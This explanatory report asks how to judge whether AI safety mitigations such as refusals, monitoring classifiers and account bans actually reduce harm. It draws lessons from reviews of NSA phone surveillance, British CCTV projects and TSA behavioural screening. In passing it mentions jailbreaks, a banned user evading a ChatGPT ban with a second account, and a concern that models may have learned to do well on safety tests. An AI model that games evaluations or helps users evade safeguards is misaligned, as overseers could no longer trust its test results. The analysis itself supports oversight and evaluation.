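# Measuring whether AI safety mitigations work when nobody has defined success

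## What does it mean to say that an AI safety mitigation works?

An AI safety mitigation is a measure a company takes to reduce the harm its AI system could do or help someone do. Developers use many, such as filtering dangerous material out of the data a model learns from and limiting who can use the most capable models. Ordinary chatbot users are most likely to encounter refusals, monitoring and usage policies.

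A developer can train a model to refuse some requests, such as a request for a text message that looks as if it came from a bank. The developer can also use a classifier to monitor conversations as they take place, without users seeing it. A classifier is a program, often itself a language model, that sorts text into categories. It might flag a conversation as probable spam when a user asks for the four-hundredth variation on the same advertisement. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the product, and the company can enforce it by closing accounts, such as the account of someone who uses a chatbot to help run a fake online shop.

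Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes all of these as layers of one system around its Claude models, including classifiers that have to process trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). Anthropic says its aims include "preventing misuse that could cause real-world harm", so the natural test of a mitigation is whether it reduces harm. Companies rarely publish evidence of this, and most of what they do publish addresses the easier question of whether the mitigation ran as designed.

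### Performance and effectiveness

*Plots, murders, and money* (Cayford, Pieters and Hijzen, 2018) distinguishes performance from effectiveness in intelligence surveillance, a field in which oversight bodies seldom checked for themselves whether a programme achieved its purpose. Performance is a technology's ability to function correctly. A technology is effective if it has a desirable impact that "can be observed as contributing toward the sought-after security goal". For example, a system for intercepting email performs if it accurately captures the emails of the people it targets, and it is effective if capturing those emails helps to dismantle the criminal organisation. The paper treats cost and proportionality (the loss of privacy weighed against the gain in security) separately from effectiveness in this strict sense. That separation is sensible because a mitigation can reduce harm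 and still not justify the burden it places on its users.

A safety system can detect misuse without preventing harm, as a mass shooting in Canada shows. In June 2025, OpenAI's misuse-scanning systems flagged a ChatGPT account, and the company banned it for violating the usage policy, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). In February 2026, the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had not told the police about the account because it judged that the activity fell below its threshold for a referral, according to Turki's *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter* (2026). The shooter also had a second account, which OpenAI found only after the police had named her, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

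The classifier worked, and so did the ban, in the sense that it closed the first account. The system for keeping banned users from signing up again failed. The deaths show that the mitigations did not prevent this attack, but not how many other attacks bans have prevented or whether ChatGPT made any difference to this one.

### From activity to outcome

People who evaluate public programmes have a standard way of laying out what has to happen between running a programme and doing some good. In GAO's *Program Evaluation* (2021), a glossary from the US Congress's audit office, it goes by the name of a logic model: a diagram that runs from inputs and activities to outputs and then to outcomes. Outputs are the amount of product or service that a programme delivers. Outcomes are the results that somebody wanted from it. (GAO uses "performance" more broadly than Cayford and colleagues do, to cover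 progress towards any goal an agency has set itself.)

For a fraud classifier, the activity is scanning conversations, the output is a number of flags, and the outcome is that fewer people lose their savings. The flags lead to that outcome only if the flagged conversations were really about fraud, a person or an automatic rule acted on the flags in time, the fraudster had no easy way to continue, and the fraud would otherwise have succeeded.

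Proxy measures fall between outputs and outcomes. They stand in for harm and are easier to observe. The most common are test scores. For a classifier, these are usually recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, and precision, the share of flagged cases that are harmful.

| Mitigation | Activity | Output measure | Proxy measure | Outcome measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines harmful requests | Requests refused | Refusal rate on a fixed set of test prompts | Money that victims lose to scams written with the model |
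| Monitoring | A classifier scans conversations | Conversations flagged | Recall and precision on labelled examples | Attacks that users carry out with the model's help |
| Usage policy | The company closes accounts | Accounts banned | Share of banned users who fail to return | Harm that would-be repeat offenders go on to do |

Companies have plenty of output measures. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026. It gives no figure for harm alongside that number, and the number is hard to interpret without one. A rise in bans could mean that misuse grew, that detection improved, or that the same few spammers opened more accounts.

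Proxies such as scores on benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) look more scientific, but nobody has established how those scores relate to harm in the world. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% of them reduce safety to a pass-or-fail rate. They call this a "proxy-of-a-proxy" because test designers first turn an idea such as safety into a set of prompts, then turn the model's answers into a score. They point out that halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm users experience.

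They suggest a partial fix, which is to multiply the share of test requests that a model fails to refuse by how common such requests are in real use. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, had similar refusal rates for self-harm (97.8%) and for hate and toxicity (95.1%). But about 5 in every 10,000 real user queries concerned self-harm, compared with about 14 for hate and toxicity. Multiplying gives roughly 11 unrefused requests per million queries for self-harm and 69 for hate and toxicity, a sixfold difference. These figures estimate how often the model would answer, but they don't measure what anyone did with the answers.

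Scores can also rise for reasons unrelated to mitigations. AI companies present benchmark results as signs of progress on safety when they release a model, but the scores often rise with general capability, according to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). A larger model may score higher because it is better at most things. The studies surveyed in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) also consistently point to substantial disagreement among safety benchmarks.

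### The effect is a difference

Effectiveness has a simple definition in arithmetic. Let H0 be the harm that would occur without the mitigation, and H1 the harm that occurs with it in place, for the same users over the same period. The effect of the mitigation is

D = H0 − H1

and the relative reduction is

R = 1 − H1/H0.

D is in units of harm, such as victims or dollars, and R is a proportion. Having both helps, because an R of one half could mean two fewer victims or two thousand fewer.

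Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests for help with fraud in a month, each from a different person who intends to commit it. The filter misses no such requests and blocks nobody by mistake, so its recall and precision are both perfect. If a chatbot answered these requests, one in a hundred would end with a victim losing money, so without the filter there would be 100 victims, and H0 is 100. But if all 10,000 people get the same help from another tool after being refused, there are still 100 victims. H1 is then also 100, and D and R are both zero, even though the filter worked as designed.

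If 3,000 of those people had given up instead, there would have been 70 victims and R would have been 0.3. The company would have logged 10,000 blocked requests in either case.

A slightly more general version brings out what matters. Let r be the filter's recall and s the share of blocked people who find equally good help elsewhere. The requests that still end in help are the ones the filter missed, 1 − r, plus the ones it blocked to no purpose, r × s. Subtracting both from 1 gives

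R = r(1 − s).

A perfect filter (r = 1) on a chatbot with many equally capable rivals, where 90% of the people it blocks go elsewhere (s = 0.9), has an R of 0.10. A filter that catches only 60% of requests (r = 0.6), on a model so far ahead of its rivals that only 20% of the people it blocks find a substitute (s = 0.2), has an R of 0.48, even though the first filter would score much higher on any test of performance. The formula leaves a lot out. For example, it treats every request as equally dangerous. R can also be negative, if people who are refused move to a tool that gives them better help than they would otherwise have had. Still, a developer needs at least a rough estimate of s, as well as r, to report the filter's effect.

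H0 is harder to measure than H1. When the filter is on, nobody can observe what the same users would have done that month without it, so H0 is always an estimate. H1 describes what actually happened, though it is also hard to observe because a company sees the conversation but seldom what the user did next. GAO reserves the term "impact evaluation" for studies that estimate what would have happened without the programme. That estimate might be based on similar users without the filter, an earlier month, or what people could have done with a search engine, and the size of the effect depends heavily on which of these the evaluator picks.

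The definition is stricter than the one Cayford and colleagues use. An intercepted email can contribute to breaking up a gang that the police were about to arrest anyway. In that case the contribution is observable, but D is zero.

An average can also mislead because it hides whom a mitigation affects. The *Magenta Book*, the UK government's central guidance on evaluation, covers "for whom and why" an intervention has effects, as well as how large they are. If a refusal stops a thousand curious teenagers but no professional criminals, R may be fairly high when the evaluator counts people and close to zero when the evaluator counts money stolen.

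### Claims precise enough to check

AI developers assess their mitigations, and they describe the purpose in terms very close to D. The fullest account of industry practice is the *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members are leading AI developers. The report covers the most serious risks, such as help with biological weapons or with attacks on critical infrastructure. According to the report, effectiveness assessments verify whether mitigations "achieve their intended risk reduction".

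The tests it lists mostly measure performance. Developers measure the precision and recall of classifiers, and how often their systems detect jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals). They hire red teams, outside specialists who attack the safeguards as an adversary would, and pay bounties to people who find holes. These tests are worth doing, and are probably the right ones for r. It mentions a comparison with an "unmitigated baseline", which is what H0 amounts to, only as an example of work that some developers and outside researchers "have begun exploring". That work would draw on experts' estimates of how many adversaries there are and how hard they would try.

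Developers then decide whether the residual risk, the risk that remains with the mitigations in place, is acceptable. That is a reasonable question before releasing a model, but it concerns only H1, so a model that nobody could misuse would pass even if its filter did nothing.

Nobody can verify that a mitigation reduced risk as intended until somebody has stated the intended reduction. Ajeya Cotra, who works on outside investigations of AI companies, thinks the companies have not yet done this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that their claims are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove, and that talk of verifying and auditing is premature. She first wants more evidence: concrete hypotheses about risk, many ways of testing them, and publication in enough detail that outside scientists can draw their own conclusions without trusting the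 evaluator's judgment.

Cotra is writing about loss of control, the risk that AI systems escape human direction. The science there is young, and she worries that training may simply have taught models to do well on the tests. Fraud and spam should be easier to measure because they have victims, some of whom complain to banks and the police. Her diagnosis also applies to refusals and bans, but the state of the science is less of an excuse for vague claims about everyday misuse. An outsider could not show that "Our safeguards are robust" is false. A company could be proved wrong if it said, "Over six months, our filter cut the number of people defrauded by users of our model by at least a fifth, compared with similar users who did not have it," and it would have to know something about H0 to say so.

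Others have reached similar conclusions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists the limited evidence on how well safeguards work across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers and notes that developers vary widely in how much they share. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urges Anthropic to replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk.

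The question is now pressing because six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have agreed under an accord with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Their minimum internal standards for safety controls are due on 31 January 2027. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, observes that the accord calls for outsiders to assess whether the controls work but doesn't define who is qualified to do so or what independence requires, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. Even if the accord settled who may audit, the auditor would still have to decide what "work" means. An auditor with access to a company's classifiers could measure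 their recall in a few weeks. To report on the effect, the auditor would also need an estimate of H0, which neither a list of approved auditors nor a rule about conflicts of interest would provide.

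## Why did reviewers of intelligence surveillance disagree about whether it worked?

Reviewers of American phone surveillance had access to the secret case files, and few outside auditors of AI companies get comparable access. They still disagreed about whether the surveillance worked, mostly because they used different tests of success.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, began collecting Americans' phone records in bulk soon after the attacks of 11 September 2001. From 2006 it relied on Section 215 of the Patriot Act, and a secret court renewed its permission about every 90 days. The public learned of the programme in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked documents about it to the Guardian.

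The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency with five members from both parties, reviewed the programme. *Statement of David Medine, Chairman, Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (Medine, 2014), given to Congress, describes how it worked. Phone companies gave the NSA records of nearly all their calls, showing which numbers were in contact, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. The NSA kept the records for five years. Before an analyst could search for a number, one of 22 designated officials had to find a reasonable suspicion that it was associated with terrorism. The analyst could then look up every number in contact with it, every number in contact with those, and one further round of contacts, for a total of three "hops". If every phone had 100 contacts, one search could reach about a million numbers. The NSA sent the FBI any numbers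 that looked interesting as leads.

### Counting the successes

Two weeks after the first leaks, President Obama defended the programme in Berlin by saying that the government knew of at least 50 threats that the surveillance had averted. Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) set out to check this claim in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* The intelligence agencies' own list had 54 entries, which people often described as 54 disrupted plots.

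The list amounted to a weaker claim than that. PCLOB's *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) says it contained events in which either of two programmes had "contributed to a success story", and that only 12 of them involved the phone records. The other programme, which operates under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, collects the content of emails and calls by targeting foreigners outside the United States.

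Bergen and his colleagues at the New America Foundation, a think tank, used public court records and news coverage to examine what had started the investigations in 225 cases against people whom the United States linked to al-Qaida. MPR News' *Review of terrorism cases finds NSA spying helped very little* (2014) reported that traditional methods had started most of the investigations and that the researchers called the government's claims "overblown". By their count, the phone records had an identifiable role in starting at most 1.8% of the cases, and Section 702 in 4.4%.

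Wittes (2014), in *A Critique of the New America Foundation’s Recent NSA Report*, called the study "fatally flawed", and its method has obvious limits. Court records can leave out classified sources. The study counts only how a case began, so it would leave out phone records that helped halfway through an investigation. A sample of people charged in American courts also misses plots abroad, where a foreign intelligence programme does much of its work.

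PCLOB's members received classified briefings, so they did not have to rely on court records. They examined all 12 phone-record cases, asking what the records had achieved in each and whether a narrower request would have achieved the same. They then sorted the cases into seven kinds of success, some of which overlapped.

| Kind of success | Cases | The Board's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Showing that a foreign suspect or plot had no US contacts | 5 | Helps to direct effort, but in cases where there is no threat to the United States |
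| Adding or confirming details about known suspects or plots | 7 | Nearly always duplicated what the FBI had found by other means |
| Ranking urgent leads | 4 | Never helped to disrupt an attack |
| Identifying an unknown suspect | 1 | He had sent money to a terrorist group, and the FBI might have found him anyway |
| Discovering that a known suspect had entered the country | 0 | No known instance |
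| Discovering a plot | 0 | No known instance |
| Disrupting a plot | 0 | No known instance |

The Board found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme "made a concrete difference in the outcome" of an investigation.

The foiled plot to bomb the New York subway, one of the most common examples in the public debate, illustrates the finding. In September 2009 the NSA intercepted emails in which someone in the United States asked an al-Qaida courier in Pakistan how to mix explosives. The FBI traced them to Najibullah Zazi, who lived near Denver, and followed him to New York. He gave up the plan when he learned that agents were watching him. The phone records' only concrete contribution was a previously unknown number for one of his accomplices, whom the FBI already knew about and did not arrest until January 2010. PCLOB saw no sign that the speed of the searches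 or the five years of stored records had helped.

### One case, three verdicts

The single suspect in the fourth row of the table was Basaaly Moalin, of San Diego. In 2007 the NSA was tracking a phone number in Somalia that it associated with the terrorist group al-Shabaab, and it found an indirect connection to a number in San Diego. The FBI linked the San Diego number to investigations it already had open and identified the user as Moalin. It had investigated him some years earlier and dropped the case for lack of information, and it now reopened it. In 2013 a jury convicted him and three other men of funding al-Shabaab.

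The intelligence agencies' test for their list of 54 was whether the programme had contributed to the result. By that test, the programme worked in this case, since PCLOB describes the NSA's tip as the catalyst for the FBI's investigation.

The programme does much worse if the test is whether it was necessary. FBI agents might well have noticed on their own that several of their investigations led to the same number. The NSA also started from one specific foreign number, and the government could have asked phone companies for that number's calls without collecting everyone else's. The Board accepted that conventional methods might have been less likely to find the connection, but it was not convinced that finding it required bulk collection.

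A third test is whether the programme was faster than the alternative. It probably was, since separate requests to each phone company could take days or longer. But the FBI was not racing to stop an attack, and the Board knew of nothing to suggest that speed mattered here.

None of these tests measures the programme's effect on harm. To measure that, a reviewer would have to estimate what al-Shabaab would have done with the money. The necessity test comes closest because the reviewer has to judge what would have happened without the programme, though only to the investigation. Almost any tool that investigators regularly consult will pass the contribution test.

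The programme may also have contributed less to the Moalin case than officials' public statements suggested. In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions but ruled that the bulk collection had broken the law. The judges had read the classified record, and they said it did not fit the impression those statements gave of the programme's role.

### The value of a programme that has not worked yet

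Two Board members, Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, dissented from the recommendation to shut the programme down. They had access to the same files as the majority, and in their separate statements in PCLOB's report they disputed little about what happened in the 12 cases.

Brand argued against judging a preventive programme by whether it has already been the key to stopping an attack. She saw the surveillance programme's main benefit as giving investigators immediate access to the records if they needed them, and said its usefulness "may not be fully realized" until the next large-scale plot. She thought the records could have helped prevent the attacks of 2001.

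That claim rests largely on the case of Khalid al-Mihdhar, one of the hijackers, who phoned an al-Qaida safe house in Yemen from San Diego in early 2000. The NSA listened to the calls without knowing where he was. The majority answered that the NSA knew the safe house's number, so the government could have asked American phone companies who was calling it. The CIA also knew that Mihdhar had a visa for the United States and did not tell the FBI.

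Cook objected that the majority treated stopping a specific attack as the most important measure of success, and possibly the only one. She also valued help with ranking leads, confirmation of intelligence from other sources, and the "peace of mind" that comes from ruling out an American connection. But she agreed that the government had not yet shown that the programme, as it then operated, justified its risks to privacy.

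Some officials compared the programme to a burglar alarm or fire insurance, which are worth having even if there has never been a break-in or a fire. The majority replied that terrorists had planned or attempted attacks, and that the programme had given no advance notice of the subway plot, the attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009 or the failed car bomb in Times Square.

Three misses are weaker evidence than they may seem. If the programme had an independent 50% chance of warning of each plot, it would miss three in a row one time in eight. If the chance were 20%, it would miss all three about half the time. The record is therefore evidence against the programme usually giving warning, but it is quite compatible with the programme warning of a fifth of plots, which could still be very valuable.

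The disagreement was therefore about which side should prevail when the evidence is this thin. Medine quoted the commission that investigated the 2001 attacks, which put the burden on the executive to show that a power "actually materially enhances security". Brand thought the programme intruded little on privacy in practice because so few of the records were ever looked at, so she was willing to keep it for its potential. Both positions are coherent, and more case files of the same kind would not have settled the disagreement.

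In 2015, Congress replaced the programme with one in which phone companies kept the records and the NSA could request those within two hops of a court-approved number. *Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board Releases Report on NSA Call Detail* (Setzer, 2020) summarises the Board's review of the replacement, which yielded one significant investigation. Between 2015 and 2019, 15 intelligence reports cited the records, and only two of them gave the FBI information it did not have from elsewhere. After one of the two, the FBI vetted a person and decided that no further action was needed.

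The programme cost about $100 million, or nearly $7 million per report, $50 million per report with unique information, and $100 million per significant investigation. A sponsor who cited the first of these ratios could make the programme look much cheaper than a critic who cited the last, which is 15 times as high. Neither ratio measures the cost per attack prevented.

### Favourable verdicts

In July 2014, six months after its report on the phone records, the Board concluded that another surveillance program, Section 702, was valuable. In about 30 of the cases it reviewed, information from Section 702 first alerted the government to a suspect or plot. In about 20 more, the information supported an investigation already under way. The phone records had led to one previously unknown suspect and no unknown plots.

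The subway plot shows why reviewers judged the two programmes so differently. The government learned of the plot from the emails to the courier in Pakistan, which it collected under Section 702. Without them, the attack might well have gone ahead. A critic could still ask whether the NSA needed Section 702 to read the messages of a courier it was already watching. The Board thought the usual alternative, a separate court order for each target with a higher standard of proof, would have been much less flexible. But the question of whether Section 702 was necessary is about how the government found the plot, whereas the other programme's role in the case comes down to one phone number belonging to a man the FBI already knew.

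David Anderson, then Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, examined a wider set of bulk powers in 2016: intercepting communications, acquiring records of them, hacking devices and holding large sets of personal data. He asked whether each power had made, or could make, a significant contribution to the agencies' work, and whether another method would have achieved the same result. His team reviewed about 60 case studies from the agencies, along with the underlying intelligence reports and internal documents.

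According to Cayford and colleagues, Anderson concluded that the powers were effective in achieving operational aims, though for bulk hacking, which was largely untried, he found a distinct but not yet proven case. He accepted that other methods might have worked in some instances, but found that they would often have been slower or more intrusive. This test is stricter than asking only whether a power contributed, but looser than strict necessity, because a power can pass even when a substitute exists if the substitute is bad enough.

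His verdict on phone records and the Board's can both be right, because the two countries used their records very differently. The NSA searched for fewer than 300 starting numbers in 2012. In 2015 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, made 20,042 applications to look at bulk communications data, covering 122,579 items. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, identified 141,251 addresses or identifiers that contributed directly to an intelligence report. These figures only measure output, but a tool that investigators use every day has many more chances to make a difference than one they use a few times a week. It would be a mistake to apply either country's finding to the other just because both concern phone records.

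### What case files can show

All of these reviews relied on cases, which is reasonable because controlled comparisons like those researchers have run on street cameras would be very hard to do here. Terrorist attacks are rare, so even if a programme halved them, the effect might take decades to show up in the statistics. It would also be difficult to run an experiment that left half the country's phones out of the database, because the agencies would not disclose which half, and much of the database's value is supposed to lie in connecting any phone to any other.

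Unlike statistics, a case file also shows which information arrived first, who acted on it and what they already knew. From the subway file, a careful reader can work out that the case would have gone almost the same way without the phone records but might have gone completely differently without the emails. This counterfactual estimate for a single event relies on judgement, but another reader with the same access can check it.

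The main weakness of case studies is that the sponsor usually chooses them. The American agencies compiled their list of 54 after the leaks, when they badly needed successes, and Anderson's case studies came from the agencies whose powers he was reviewing. His access to internal documents gave him some protection against a flattering selection, but he could not determine from them how often the same powers had produced nothing.

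Letting an agency choose which cases are reviewed weakens favourable findings more than unfavourable ones. If an agency picks its 12 best cases and none shows that the programme made a concrete difference, the rest are unlikely to do better, so the Board's negative finding on the phone records is fairly strong. It would be weaker if the agencies had held back their best cases to protect secrets, though the Board reported that they cooperated fully. Thirty good cases under Section 702 show that the programme sometimes finds plots, but not how often it does so or how many false leads it produces. Similarly, AI companies' published accounts of misuse they have caught are evidence that a safeguard can work, but they don't show how much harm it prevents.

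With fewer than 300 starting numbers in a year, reviewers could have done better by following up every one, or a random sample, and recording what the FBI did with each lead. That would have given them a denominator. They still could not have measured deterrence, because a plot that someone never starts for fear of surveillance leaves no record. But the phone records programme was secret until 2013, so it can hardly have deterred many people before then.

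### Measures without agreement

Reviews as thorough as PCLOB's are unusual. Cayford and colleagues examined about 150 American and British documents, most from 2006 to 2016, and found that oversight bodies seldom check effectiveness. Only PCLOB explicitly assessed the effectiveness of specific programmes on its own initiative, and it took up those programmes only after the leaks, when Congress and the President asked for a review. The only other assessment the researchers found, an audit of the NSA's TRAILBLAZER system, followed a complaint about waste.

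In *The effectiveness of surveillance technology*, Cayford and Pieters (2018) identified seven measures that officials in this period used when they talked about success: thwarted attacks, lives saved, criminal organisations destroyed, output, context, support and informed policy-makers. They analysed 42 documents, mainly speeches, testimony and writings by current and former heads of the NSA, the CIA and GCHQ, and carried out eight interviews. They studied what officials said and did not try to establish whether it was true.

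The first three on that list are outcomes, or close to them. The other four describe what intelligence supplies to the people who use it, and a programme can do well on all four without changing how much harm occurs. Judging a programme by those four may be reasonable for an agency whose job is to inform policy, since an accurate briefing may improve a president's decisions in ways that nobody can trace. But it allows an official to answer a question about attacks with a figure about reports. Cayford and Pieters also found that officials rarely discussed cost, even though cost drove the formal evaluations that did take place.

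In her dissent, Cook had urged the agencies to develop metrics for the value of their programmes, particularly compared with other tools. The Board's report on Section 702 likewise recommended a comprehensive way to assess the effectiveness of counterterrorism programmes. Neither request produced a measure that both sides accept. When Section 702 was up for renewal in 2023, the White House pointed out that 59% of the articles in the President's daily intelligence briefing the year before had contained information from it. That figure is a good measure of how much the government uses the programme, but it doesn't measure what would have happened without it.

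The authority for Section 702 lapsed in June 2026, and its renewal was still in dispute in November. The law does not define success, so supporters can cite plots the programme helped uncover, while opponents can reply that a court order for each target would have uncovered them too. Both can be right about the same cases. To narrow that disagreement, Congress could require an independent reviewer to draw a random sample of terrorism investigations each year and report how many depended on information the government could not have obtained in time with an individual order.

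## What changed when cameras, airport screening and gunshot detectors were compared with a baseline?

Intelligence agencies could not realistically leave half the country's phones out of a database for comparison, but a council can put cameras on one estate and not on a similar one nearby, and an airport can search some passengers at random. Evaluators of local surveillance like this have therefore been able to estimate H0, the harm that would have occurred anyway, instead of arguing about it case by case. Their results depended heavily on what they counted and what they compared it with.

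### Street cameras and control areas

From 1998 the British government made £170 million available for 684 closed-circuit television (CCTV) projects. *Assessing the impact of CCTV* (Gill and Spriggs, 2005) evaluated 13 of them for the Home Office, the ministry that had funded them. Many of the projects had no clear objectives, partly because planners simply saw cameras as "a good thing" and partly because the available money created pressure to bid for it. Every system was broadly meant to reduce crime, so the evaluators mostly had to count everything that cameras might plausibly affect, from car theft to drunken fights.

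Gill and Spriggs compared the change in recorded crime after cameras were installed, usually over 12 months each way, with the change in a control area that had no new cameras but had a similar population, layout and crime problems. Suppose crime falls from 100 offences to 80 on an estate with cameras, and from 100 to 90 in its control area. The estimate of crime on the estate without cameras (H0) is then 90, and crime with them (H1) is 80, so the cameras prevented an estimated 10 offences. A simple before-and-after comparison would have given 20. Gill and Spriggs report the equivalent of H0 divided by H1, which is 1.125 in this example. A ratio above 1 means there was less crime than expected without the cameras.

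Only seven projects had a suitable control area, so the evaluators compared most of the others with the surrounding police division. Crime fell in six of the 13 systems with usable figures and rose in seven, and only two did significantly better than their comparison area. The average ratio was 1.02 (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.16), excluding one very unusual system, a network of car parks. In terms of R, the relative reduction in harm, that interval runs from a 14% increase in crime to a 14% reduction. The cameras may well have helped a little on average, but a large average effect is unlikely.

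The baseline matters just as much if the aim is instead to reassure residents. After the cameras were installed, people felt safer in all but one of the areas the team surveyed. But the improvement was larger than the control area's in only three of those areas, and none of the results was statistically significant.

### A fall that may have been coming anyway

One of the two significant successes was a system that Gill and Spriggs call City Outskirts. Recorded crime there fell by 28%, and the ratio was 1.38. The monthly figures make it doubtful that the cameras caused the fall. Recorded crime jumped across the whole police division six months before workers put up the camera poles, just as new Home Office rules for counting offences came in. It was already falling across the division before the poles went up. By the time the cameras were fully live, recorded crime in the target area was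 below its level before the jump. The council also improved the street lighting, and changes to parking rules left fewer cars to steal.

An unusually high figure tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, which statisticians call regression to the mean. A street that averages 50 burglaries a year might have 60 in a bad year, prompting the council to install cameras. If there are 50 burglaries the next year, that is a 17% fall that would have happened without the cameras. An AI company that adds a filter just after a surge in misuse would have the same difficulty telling whether the filter worked.

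A control area does not solve this unless it has had a similarly bad year. A longer run of figures helps more, because it shows what an ordinary year looks like. Gill and Spriggs aimed for two years of data both before and after installation, but delays limited this to eight of the 14 systems.

### Where the crime went

Cameras can also move crime elsewhere. To measure this displacement, Gill and Spriggs drew a buffer zone around each target area where crime had fallen and checked whether crime had risen there. If a target area has 30 fewer offences than expected and its buffer zone has 20 more, the net reduction is 10. Crime can also fall in nearby streets when offenders avoid them because they are unsure how far the cameras reach, an effect criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

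Displacement was uncommon. Total crime moved into the buffer zone in one system, burglary did so in another, and vehicle crime moved into the gaps between cameras in a third. This is fairly reassuring, though crime figures from a buffer zone can't show whether thieves drove to another town or switched from stealing cars to cheque fraud.

Displacement can also make a control area misleading. Shoplifting rose significantly in a system called Borough Town after its cameras were installed, most likely because shops in the control area had just started using a radio network to warn each other about thieves, who then moved to Borough Town. Anyone relying on the comparison alone would have concluded that the cameras increased shoplifting.

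### Why car parks did better than city centres

The clearest success was Hawkeye, a system of 600 cameras in 60 car parks attached to the public transport network north of London. Vehicle crime there fell by 73%, and it fell steadily as cameras went live in more car parks, which is hard to explain by coincidence. Most of the other security improvements came later, when crime was already low. Gill and Spriggs could not find a suitable control area, so they compared vehicle crime in the Hawkeye car parks with the vehicle crime that the British Transport Police recorded across England.

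Crime fell by 80% in the car parks with the most crime per space before installation, 62% in the middle group and 37% in the group with the least. Regression to the mean probably accounts for some of that pattern, since the evaluators sorted the car parks by their figures for a single year. It cannot account for all of it, because regression alone should have raised crime in the safest car parks.

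Cameras have several advantages in a car park. There are few ways in and out, Hawkeye's cameras covered at least 95% of the ground, and signs at each entrance warned of them. The evaluators also counted only vehicle crime there, and stealing a car usually takes some planning. In a city centre, people can enter from any direction, and much of the crime is impulsive and involves alcohol. People who start fights while drunk are unlikely to be thinking about cameras.

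City-centre cameras can raise recorded crime, because operators spot incidents that nobody would have reported. In one centre, a police officer sat in the control room on Friday and Saturday nights and sent colleagues to trouble more quickly, and recorded public order offences rose. Recorded crime therefore depended partly on the camera system it was used to evaluate.

The type of crime is only part of the explanation. Across the systems other than Hawkeye, the average ratio for vehicle crime was only 1.05, which was not statistically significant. Cameras seem to work only when both the offence and the place are suitable, and perhaps only alongside other measures. An earlier review by Brandon Welsh and David Farrington, which Gill and Spriggs discuss, found a 41% reduction in vehicle crime in car parks, but all five schemes also included other measures, such as better lighting.

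*CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) combined four decades of evaluations and found a modest but significant reduction in crime overall. According to the Crime and Justice Research Alliance's summary, the effects were most notable in car parks, but crime also fell significantly in residential areas. Cameras did better when staff actively monitored them or when they were combined with other measures. These findings are compatible with the Home Office results, because a study of a dozen systems with an uncertainty of 14% either way could easily miss a modest effect that a much larger collection of studies would detect.

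The reliability of the pooled result depends on the studies behind it. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, a 2020 review by the same four researchers included 76 studies, each with crime figures from before and after installation for both a target and a control area, and at least 20 crimes beforehand. Those conditions exclude the weakest designs but don't rule out regression to the mean. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation rates its confidence in the review by Piza and colleagues as "low". It is reasonable to believe that cameras reduce car crime in car parks, but whether they do anything else is much less certain.

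### Airport screening and the random passenger

The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) began testing a programme called SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques) in 2003. Officers watched people queuing at checkpoints and gave them points for signs of stress, fear or deception. Officers searched and casually questioned passengers who had enough points. If a passenger then reached a higher threshold, or if officers found something like a forged passport, the officers called the police. By 2012 about 3,000 officers were doing this at 176 airports, and the programme had cost about $900 million since 2007.

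The TSA deployed SPOT nationwide before anyone had validated its scientific basis, according to GAO's *Aviation Security* (2010). The agency did have a count of arrests. Between May 2004 and August 2008, about 2 billion passengers boarded at SPOT airports. Officers picked out 151,943 of them and referred 14,104 to the police, who arrested 1,083. The most common grounds for arrest were being in the country illegally (427), outstanding warrants (209), fraudulent documents (166) and suspected drugs (125). SPOT officials told GAO that they did not know whether the programme had ever led to the arrest of a terrorist.

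The arrests are poor evidence that SPOT could find terrorists. Anyone who stops 150,000 people, however they choose them, will find some with outstanding warrants or drugs, so the number of arrests means little without a baseline. And even if the officers were better than chance at spotting people with forged passports, that skill might not help them find terrorists. Someone with a forged passport has good reason to be nervous at a checkpoint, but someone travelling to a terrorist training camp with a genuine passport and nothing illegal in their luggage may be calm.

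GAO found that at least 16 people allegedly involved in terrorist plots had passed through SPOT airports, on at least 23 occasions. One of them flew from Newark in 2008 to train in Pakistan for the New York subway plot. GAO could not confirm that SPOT officers were on duty at the right checkpoints, so the officers may not have had a chance to spot them. GAO suggested studying airport video of such people to find out whether they had shown any of the signs that officers look for.

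The Department of Homeland Security, the TSA's parent department, commissioned a study that did have a baseline. Over 11 months at 43 airports, officers searched 23,265 passengers they had referred in the usual way and 71,589 they were supposed to select at random. Random selection is an attractive baseline because it estimates how much officers would find if they ignored behaviour. Passengers counted as hits if they had fraudulent documents, had a serious prohibited or illegal item, were arrested, or met any combination of these criteria. The study found that SPOT was between 4 and 52 times as likely as random selection to identify a "high-risk" passenger, depending on the outcome used.

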